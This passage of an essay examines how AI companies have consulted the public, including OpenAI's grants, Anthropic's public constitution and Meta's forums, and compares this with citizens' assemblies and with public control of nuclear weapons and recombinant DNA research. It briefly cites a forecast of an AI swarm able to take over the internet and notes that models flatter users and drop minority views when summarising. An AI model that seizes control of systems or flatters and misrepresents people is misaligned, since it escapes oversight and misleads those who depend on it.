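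There may not be much calm left to write one. The new Congress convenes in January, and Amodei's September forecast of a swarm able to take over the internet points to between March and September 2027.

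## What developers have let the public decide

Congress can write rules for AI in advance, but the companies developing it already write most of them. Since 2022, several have asked members of the public to help. They often call this "democratising AI", a phrase they also use for making AI easier to buy.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratising AI". Democratising use means making AI cheap and easy for many people to use. Democratising development means letting more people build or modify it, for example by publishing a model that anyone can download. Democratising profits means spreading the money, perhaps through taxes or a company's binding promise to give away extraordinary gains. Democratising governance means giving the people affected more influence over all these decisions, including whether to restrict access.

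A company can give the public access to its AI while seeming to offer a say in how it is governed. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, used the motto "AI by the people, for the people" to describe its own decision to let anyone download its model. The motto echoes Lincoln's description of democratic government. Altman has written that OpenAI wants the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". OpenAI could keep the promise about access by selling subscriptions, without giving subscribers a vote on governance.

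The four aims can also conflict. An AI tool that designs medicines can design poisons too, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need it. An informed public might restrict it to licensed laboratories, which would make its governance more democratic but its use less so. Seger and colleagues give governance priority, because they think wide access is good only if the people it affects want it. They suggest the term "broad accessibility" for anyone who only means "available to everyone".

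### Ten grants and a public constitution

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders admitted that they didn't know how to let the world decide democratically on the bounds of AI. Three days later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced that the company's nonprofit arm was offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in doing so. The experiments were to concern how models behave, within limits set by law. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI encouraged questions that call for more than a yes or no. That is sensible advice for deciding how a chatbot should behave, but it steers applicants away from asking whether to build a stronger model at all.

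According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. Each team tried its own method on its own participants, so the programme had no single sample or result. One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for guidelines that people with opposing politics could all support. Every guideline that its American participants produced, including one on vaccine information, won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. OpenAI published the teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

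Anthropic went further that year and trained a model on principles that members of the public had written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for large groups to make decisions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter left out the people who knew least about the technology, although it will affect them too.

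Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, software divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

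score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group. Suppose 95 per cent of group A agreed with a statement but only 50 per cent of group B did. The score would be 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, however large group A was. If group A contained nine-tenths of the participants, more than 90 per cent of all participants would agree with the statement, but it would still fall short of the effective cut-off of 0.723. Even a statement backed by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would just miss, with a score of 0.72. The cut-off resulted from the researchers' decision to accept the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas, partly to make the result comparable with Anthropic's own constitution, the document that guides its Claude models, which contained 95 distinct ideas.

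About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well at mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as disability. But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

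Anthropic used the public constitution for a research model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the company later used one clause from that constitution to train a model it released.

### Forums and ranked answers

Meta's community forums give participants more time to think. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them with the company, using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it online in groups of eight to ten with an automated moderator, question experts, and then answer the survey again. The combined result is a set of percentages before and after discussion, and Meta's staff decide what to do about them. Meta began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation, followed by a larger forum on bullying in virtual worlds. It lists three forums about AI:

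| Date | Participants | Countries | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How should AI agents interact with users and personalise their service? |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? |

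Chang, Ciesla and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people for the 2023 forum (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). Comparing participants with this group helps to separate the effect of the discussion from anything else that changed people's minds that month. Social Media Today reported that most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact.

Five other companies, including Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere, joined the 2025 forum, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced another forum,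 with more companies, for later in 2026.

A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real". Meta's main page on the forums gives one example of a product change, a tool that detects speech in virtual worlds and helps mute it. That change came from the forum on bullying, not from any of the forums on AI. Meta says that results can take time and influence many decisions. That may be true, but it makes the commitment hard for outsiders to check.

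OpenAI's newest exercise dealt more directly with the rules its products follow. *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did this without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

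The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around politics, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI takes the result as evidence that people largely agree with the Spec, but it had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than from what the Spec requires.

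Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They said they would be less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

### Scoring who holds the power

Ovadya and colleagues rate an exercise from 0 to 5 by asking which of five jobs the company has handed over. The table applies this scale to Anthropic's public constitution, Meta's forums and, for contrast, Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on whether Meta may remove particular posts.

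| Job | Public constitution | Meta's forums | Oversight Board, on single posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing the decision | Public | Public | Board |
| Specifying the decision in full | Company | Company | Board |
| Making it binding | Company | Company | Board |
| Starting the process | Company | Company | Rules fixed beforehand |
| Deciding how such processes run | Company | Company | Company |
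| Level | 1, arguably | 1 | 4 |

Anthropic's participants wrote principles, but these only informed the company's decision, because it remained free to merge, reword or ignore them. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding promise to adopt the result would have raised it to level 3, and neither change would have needed better software or more participants.

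The level describes only how much power changes hands. To judge whether a process deserves that power, Ovadya and colleagues ask separately whether participants represent the public, know enough and discuss the matter properly. In the two level-1 exercises, Anthropic's participants voted on each other's statements but had no group discussion, whereas Meta's heard from experts and debated with one another. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta, but it was not designed to represent the public. Meta has also run a series of forums that resemble the public, but it has never given any of them the power to overrule it.

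### Whether to build superintelligence, and how fast

None of these exercises asked participants whether to build superintelligence, or how fast to proceed. OpenAI asked which of four answers was best, and Meta asked how people wanted agents to behave. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records its invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A participant could have written that Anthropic shouldn't build a stronger model, but the moderators would probably have removed the statement, as they did others that couldn't serve as training principles, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

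Ovadya and colleagues think a company has more reason to hand a decision to the public when it affects third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of asking. A chatbot's tone meets these conditions only weakly, since a user who dislikes it can often switch to another chatbot. Building superintelligence meets all of them if the developers' own warnings are right. By this standard, the companies have mostly consulted the public where the case for doing so is weakest. Ovadya and colleagues suggest a more consequential subject for consultation, the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

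One project may have come closer to influencing decisions about pace. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* claims that its model evaluations, published on a platform called Weval, influenced companies' "safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025. This is the group's own account, and influencing a release date through test results is very different from letting the public vote on it.

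The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 would put the public in a much stronger position. Its proposed ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in", so scientists' assurances alone would not lift it. At present a company may go ahead if the public has expressed no view, but under the ban it would have to wait.

But the statement doesn't define buy-in. It could mean 60 per cent support in an opinion poll, a referendum in one country, or the agreement of most countries. A poll that mentioned cures for cancer would probably find more support than one that mentioned extinction, so whoever wrote the question could influence the result. If opinion changes from day to day, as OpenAI's grant teams found, a single poll would also be a poor reason to lift a ban. Endorsements by organisations don't establish public buy-in either. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*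 (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, has the support of teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and PauseAI. The coalition is unusually broad, but its leaders' signatures don't show what their members would say after hearing both sides.

### Practice or public relations

Defenders of the companies' exercises can point out that the methods work. A thousand strangers can produce usable rules, and discussion reveals more than a quick survey would. A survey might have recorded only that people distrust AI agents with their money, but the 2025 forum identified a safeguard that would make them more willing to trust the agents. Two of OpenAI's grant teams also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

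Companies may also be good places to start. Ovadya and colleagues argue that developers are closer to the facts than governments, can act faster, and can consult people across borders. Governments could then borrow methods the companies had tested. Critics say that democratic processes would slow AI down, but Ovadya and colleagues reply that such processes needn't be slow if someone invests in improving them.

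Arnstein's complaint about surveys that offer only minor choices applies to most of these exercises. Success with easy questions is weak evidence about hard ones, although defenders can reply that easy questions are a reasonable place to begin. On Anthropic's scale of disagreement, which runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. Few people object to a respectful, truthful chatbot. The agreement that Collective Dialogues found on vaccines is better evidence, because Americans were already divided on them.

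Keeping the rankings non-binding has a more respectable defence. OpenAI's reviewers worried that people who judged one answer at a time could not see the danger of repeating it to millions, as with political messages tailored to each voter. A company that had promised to obey the rankings might have had to permit this. However, the worry justifies giving the company a veto but not complete discretion. At level 2, the company could still reject a dangerous proposal on grounds it had published before the vote.

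Critics also suspect that the companies are buying legitimacy cheaply. OpenAI's ten grants cost $1 million, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into the company. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a large claim for an exercise in which about 1,000 people ranked sample answers and the company decided what to change. A reader could conclude that the public had approved much more than it had been shown. Most Americans still distrust the companies' leaders, so any attempt to buy trust this way has had little success.

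The claim that these exercises are a start is easier to test, because it implies that the public's power should grow from one to the next. OpenAI has made a real change by moving from paying for prototypes to amending its Model Spec, but its 2025 exercise was still at level 1, as were Anthropic's in 2023 and Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025. As a modest next step, Anthropic could let a representative group decide how long it waits before using a new model for AI research. The wait is now 14 days, and the company could promise to adopt any figure within a range it considered safe and affordable. This would give the public its first decision, though a narrow one, about the pace of AI development.

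### Assemblies that no company runs

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. An independent assembly could choose questions that a company would rather avoid, including yes-or-no questions. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The question went to the whole electorate in a referendum the following year, and about 66 per cent of those who voted agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

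Campaigners have proposed something similar for AI on a global scale. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wanted to add public voices to a debate that had included few. The global assembly they described was already being organised, but it would deal with climate change first. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five possible designs, including one in which citizens would review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign published recommendations for including citizens in the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

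The proposal that bears most directly on pace came 11 days after Amodei's call to slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters who doubt one another give up the stag and settle for hares. The hunters need reassurance more than punishment, as do two governments that would both slow down if they trusted each other. Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance about AI requires a way to verify that everyone is slowing down and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own thresholds. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies and states.

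Such an assembly could say with some authority how fast people want AI to advance. It would still depend on inspectors, because it couldn't see what a data centre was training. China's government would have to let its citizens speak freely and then trust the outcome. And if either country preferred winning alone to a shared slowdown, reassurance would not be enough.

An assembly might do better with a task that doesn't depend on rival governments. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and again afterwards to judge whether officials acted legitimately.

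The small size of assemblies, usually between 50 and 200 members, is a persistent difficulty. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) think AI can help far more people deliberate. A model could prompt people to reflect before they comment, summarise thousands of contributions, and keep discussions civil, all at little cost per extra person. In a British experiment that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, participants preferred group statements written by AI to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

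But popularity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Enríquez and colleagues warn that models often leave minority views out of their summaries, lean towards Western values and flatter their users. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025 when it tried using both a researcher and an automated system to turn people's rankings into rules. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated system missed this.

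Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation, since their products could put one question to hundreds of millions of people within a week. But the companies would be writing the question, supplying the software and summarising what people said about them. An independent organiser could use the same models but write the question itself and publish every contribution, so that anyone could check the summary with a different model. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published the data from their own exercises, so publication is practical, at least at the scale of a thousand people.

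## What happened with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering

Physicists and biologists warned about their own work decades before AI developers did. In 1945 some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb tried to stop their government from dropping it on a city without warning. In 1974 biologists who had learned to splice genes asked one another to pause. In both cases the public later gained some power over the technology, by routes that the first warnings hadn't mentioned.

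### Chicago, summer 1945

The first alarm about the atomic bomb was an argument for building one. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on such a weapon. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom a few months before. In late 1944 Allied investigators in Europe found that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build one, continued at full speed.

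After Germany surrendered, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory asked what the bomb was now for. A committee under the physicist James Franck answered in a report it sent to the Secretary of War in June 1945. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The Franck Report (1945) described the committee's members as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

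The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not other countries were willing to put the bomb under international control. If they were willing, the attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. If they were not, it would prove to everyone that the bomb worked, start an arms race at once and waste part of the American lead. The committee preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It conceded, as a weakness in the case for delay, that other nations might already know about the project and grow more suspicious while they waited.

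The committee forecast the arms race well. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The committee judged public opinion less well. It doubted that Americans would approve of using such a weapon first, because they had told pollsters that they opposed using poison gas on Japan. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, after the bombings, 85 per cent approved of them.

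The danger also led these scientists to consider drastic powers for the state. They wrote that without an international agreement, the only apparent protection was to scatter the country's essential industries and the people of its largest cities. They noted that this would be easier for governments with "unlimited power over the movement of population".

The report came too late to affect the decision. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and advisers, had already backed using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Four senior physicists advising the committee, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported two weeks later that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political problems the bomb raised.

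Szilard tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless detailed surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Meanwhile, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat Szilard, as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate.

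The public had no say because it didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Congress had paid about $2 billion for it, but only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Truman learned the details after he became president in April 1945. Franck's committee wanted "the highest political leadership" to decide, and Szilard appealed to the president. Under wartime secrecy, they could hardly have asked for the public to decide. The political scientist Robert Dahl later treated the control of nuclear weapons as a case of guardianship, meaning rule by those said to know best.

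### Fear as a campaign

After Hiroshima, many scientists set out to frighten the public into supporting international control of the bomb. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946. *One World or None*, a paperback published that March, argued that nations must accept a common authority over the bomb or destroy one another. It sold about 100,000 copies. One of its editors, the physicist Katharine Way, had signed Szilard's petition. In one chapter, Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan.

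The campaigners first had to fight a domestic bill, which the War Department's allies in Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced in October 1945. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and set long prison terms for security breaches. A House committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after scientists protested. Oppenheimer supported the bill, but younger colleagues formed associations, went to Washington and won over churches, unions and women's organisations. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

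The Act gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The government would own all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. This was public control in the sense that elected representatives held the power. But the Act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the country. The joint committee of Congress that supervised the commission did much of its work in secret, so voters could remove its members but couldn't find out most of what they decided.

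The campaigners failed to win international control. Franck's committee had suggested two methods, rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal went further. They thought inspectors could never keep up with a government determined to cheat, so they wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A national government would then break the rules simply by running such a plant.

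Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June, saying the choice was "between the quick and the dead". He added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. Neither side trusted the other enough for the transition to work. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment sixty years after the Franck Report, found the same questions still unresolved.

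The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that scientists' efforts to make Americans fear the bomb backfired. In his account, once the hope of a world authority had gone, many frightened Americans wanted their own country to have more bombs than anyone else. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe would have pushed opinion the same way without the warnings. But Boyer's account explains how a campaign for shared control could strengthen support for an arsenal.

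### A secret decision and a public promise

After the Soviet test of 1949, the American government had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that the weapon's unlimited destructiveness made it a danger "to humanity as a whole". Others argued that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Truman approved work on the bomb in January 1950 at a meeting of about seven minutes, after asking whether the Russians could build one. The public learned of the decision when he announced it.

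In December 1953 the next president, Dwight Eisenhower, told the United Nations that atomic war might destroy civilisation. He also offered a promise of rescue, proposing that governments hand over some of their uranium for electricity, farming and medicine. He wanted human inventiveness "consecrated" to life rather than death. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace and led to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

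Much of the promise of peaceful nuclear technology came true. Radioactive materials are now routine in medicine, and reactors supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. But that promise did little to restrain nuclear weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to about 18,600 in 1960. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

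The civilian nuclear programme gave the public a new way to object. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors under federal licences, and gave people affected by a licence the right to request a hearing. Opponents of nuclear power used these hearings for decades, but the public had no comparable right to object to hydrogen bombs.

### Milk, teeth and the test ban

The public gained influence over nuclear weapons when tests began to contaminate people. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. By the end of 1955, petitions against nuclear weapons had gathered more than 30 million signatures in Japan.

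In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The chemist Linus Pauling then collected signatures from more than 11,000 scientists who opposed nuclear testing. New organisations marched in Britain and the United States.

These campaigners could measure fallout in children's teeth. Fallout contains strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, so it passed from grass to cows and through their milk into children's bones and teeth. From 1958, a citizens' group in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and it eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that the amount of strontium-90 rose in the early 1950s.

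In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous October, and engineers had learned to test underground, so protest wasn't the only cause. But Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, mainly credited Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, with persuading Kennedy. Wiesner was well placed to know, and had no obvious reason to credit campaigners over officials like himself.

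The treaty ended most of the fallout, so campaigners had won on the part of the danger that people could detect at home, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests underground after 1963, and the protest movement shrank once milk was safe again.

In these years people used talk of human extinction for opposite purposes. Urey used it to argue for world government, Baruch for a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage, and Russell for an end to war. Claims about national survival also helped the officials who built the arsenal, because presenting an issue as a threat to survival, known as securitisation, could justify secrecy as easily as disarmament. The test-ban campaign succeeded where *One World or None* had failed partly because it asked governments to stop one specific activity, which they could do without first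 trusting a world authority.

### A pause among biologists

The biologists of the 1970s knew this history. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded in 1945, included an essay headed "Splitting Atoms and Transplanting Genes" in its *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976). Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they had an enzyme that cut DNA and left "sticky" ends, which would join to any other DNA cut the same way, so they could put a gene from a toad into a bacterium.

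Alarm about genetic engineering began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a younger scientist, phoned Berg to object, and later compared the situation to a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of his work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

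In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause until that meeting seven months later.

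Unlike the physicists, these scientists spoke before anyone had used the technique for anything practical, and the military could not stop them. They were also competing hard for discoveries and prizes, so they gave something up by pausing. But they addressed the letter to other scientists and asked the public only to wait.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, around 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg took suggestions but drew up the final invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

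David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by asking what experiments scientists should do and with what precautions. He told the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Most of the sessions were highly technical. On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. They did not formally discuss the letter.

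That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say, and that a laboratory accident could lead to lawsuits. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. In the morning someone asked whether participants would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred something more informal. He called for a final show of hands as the lunch bell rang. Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had helped to start the debate, protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against the statement.

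Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change with the evidence. A few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous germs, would have to wait.

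The NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. These ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. They applied to NIH-funded researchers but not to private companies.

### Nine citizens in Cambridge

In February 1976 Harvard placed a small notice in a local newspaper about a public meeting on plans to "renovate" laboratory space. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA. The plan was for a P3 laboratory, and some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how scientists who worried about safety invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe a university committee's review of the plan. In June a weekly paper ran the story under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard".

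The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving its central lawn for parking. He warned that a creation might escape control and "destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A residents' committee wrote that a nuclear accident would at least kill quickly, whereas death from DNA experiments might be slow and painful. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that at the first hearing, Vellucci told Harvard's delegation that most people in the room, including himself, were laypeople, and asked the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet".

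After two crowded hearings, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the halt by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

In a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because, he said, scientists had caused the dispute by disagreeing, and few who knew the subject had an open mind. He instead chose a board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Its members could hire consultants, ask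 the universities for reports and examine laboratory designs.

Its chairman, the acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, four women and four men. Park and Thacher (1977) report in *Dealing With Experts* that they met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, well-known scientists, laboratory technicians and opponents. They then deliberated for another 25 hours, by the Crimson's count.

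The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. It wrote in its final report that knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, later wrote that many claims about safety rested more on analogy and assumption than on data.

The council narrowly rejected an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work. It then voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which added several requirements to the federal guidelines:

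- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the public.
- All P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria, of which fewer than one in 100 million could be expected to pass on the new DNA outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to watch for the escape of these organisms into their workers, and report unusual illnesses.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

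The ordinance also banned the riskiest class of experiment from the city. Physical barriers were needed as well as weak bacteria because a litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria. Even if only one in 100 million survived, as many as 10,000 might remain.

The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists on both sides of the debate praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said the members had educated themselves well and judged soberly, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. But David Baltimore complained to his university that the city forbade experiments that the NIH's rules allowed.

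Park and Thacher thought the board's success depended on unusual conditions. It had members who understood political power, and a large local minority of scientists were willing to contradict Harvard. Both wrote for Science for the People, which had campaigned against the laboratory, so they had a reason to emphasise the role of dissenting scientists. But their point is plausible, because laypeople can question an expert much more effectively when another expert has told them what to ask.

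The city's rules mattered most after companies arrived. The ordinance covered all experiments in Cambridge, whoever paid for them. When the biotechnology company Biogen chose a site there in 1980, the council revived the board to study commercial production, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted a full annual review of its permit, since it was about to spend millions on the building, and the council agreed to inspections instead. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, another company looked elsewhere because residents objected to its laboratory.

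Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry, because investors preferred strict rules they knew to a fight they couldn't predict. By 2024, about 90 communities around Boston had such rules, in one of the densest biotechnology clusters in the world. The rules clearly didn't drive the industry away, though they don't fully explain its success there, since Biogen described being close to MIT or Harvard as essential in its own papers.

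### Who set the question

Fredrickson became director of the NIH a few months after Asilomar and issued the 1976 guidelines, so he was partly defending his own work. He argues that a fair judge must ignore what happened later. In 1975 the scientists did not know that the feared epidemics would never come or that the technique would be enormously useful, facts that might make their caution look foolish and any delay look harmful. They stopped before anyone was hurt, risked their own freedom to work, and let journalists record them arguing.

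Berg made a further defence in *Nature* in 2008, writing that the organisers had deliberately left out ethics and biological weapons because they had too little time even for safety. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. If the meeting had tried to settle whether people should alter human genes, it would not have reached agreement on anything in three and a half days.

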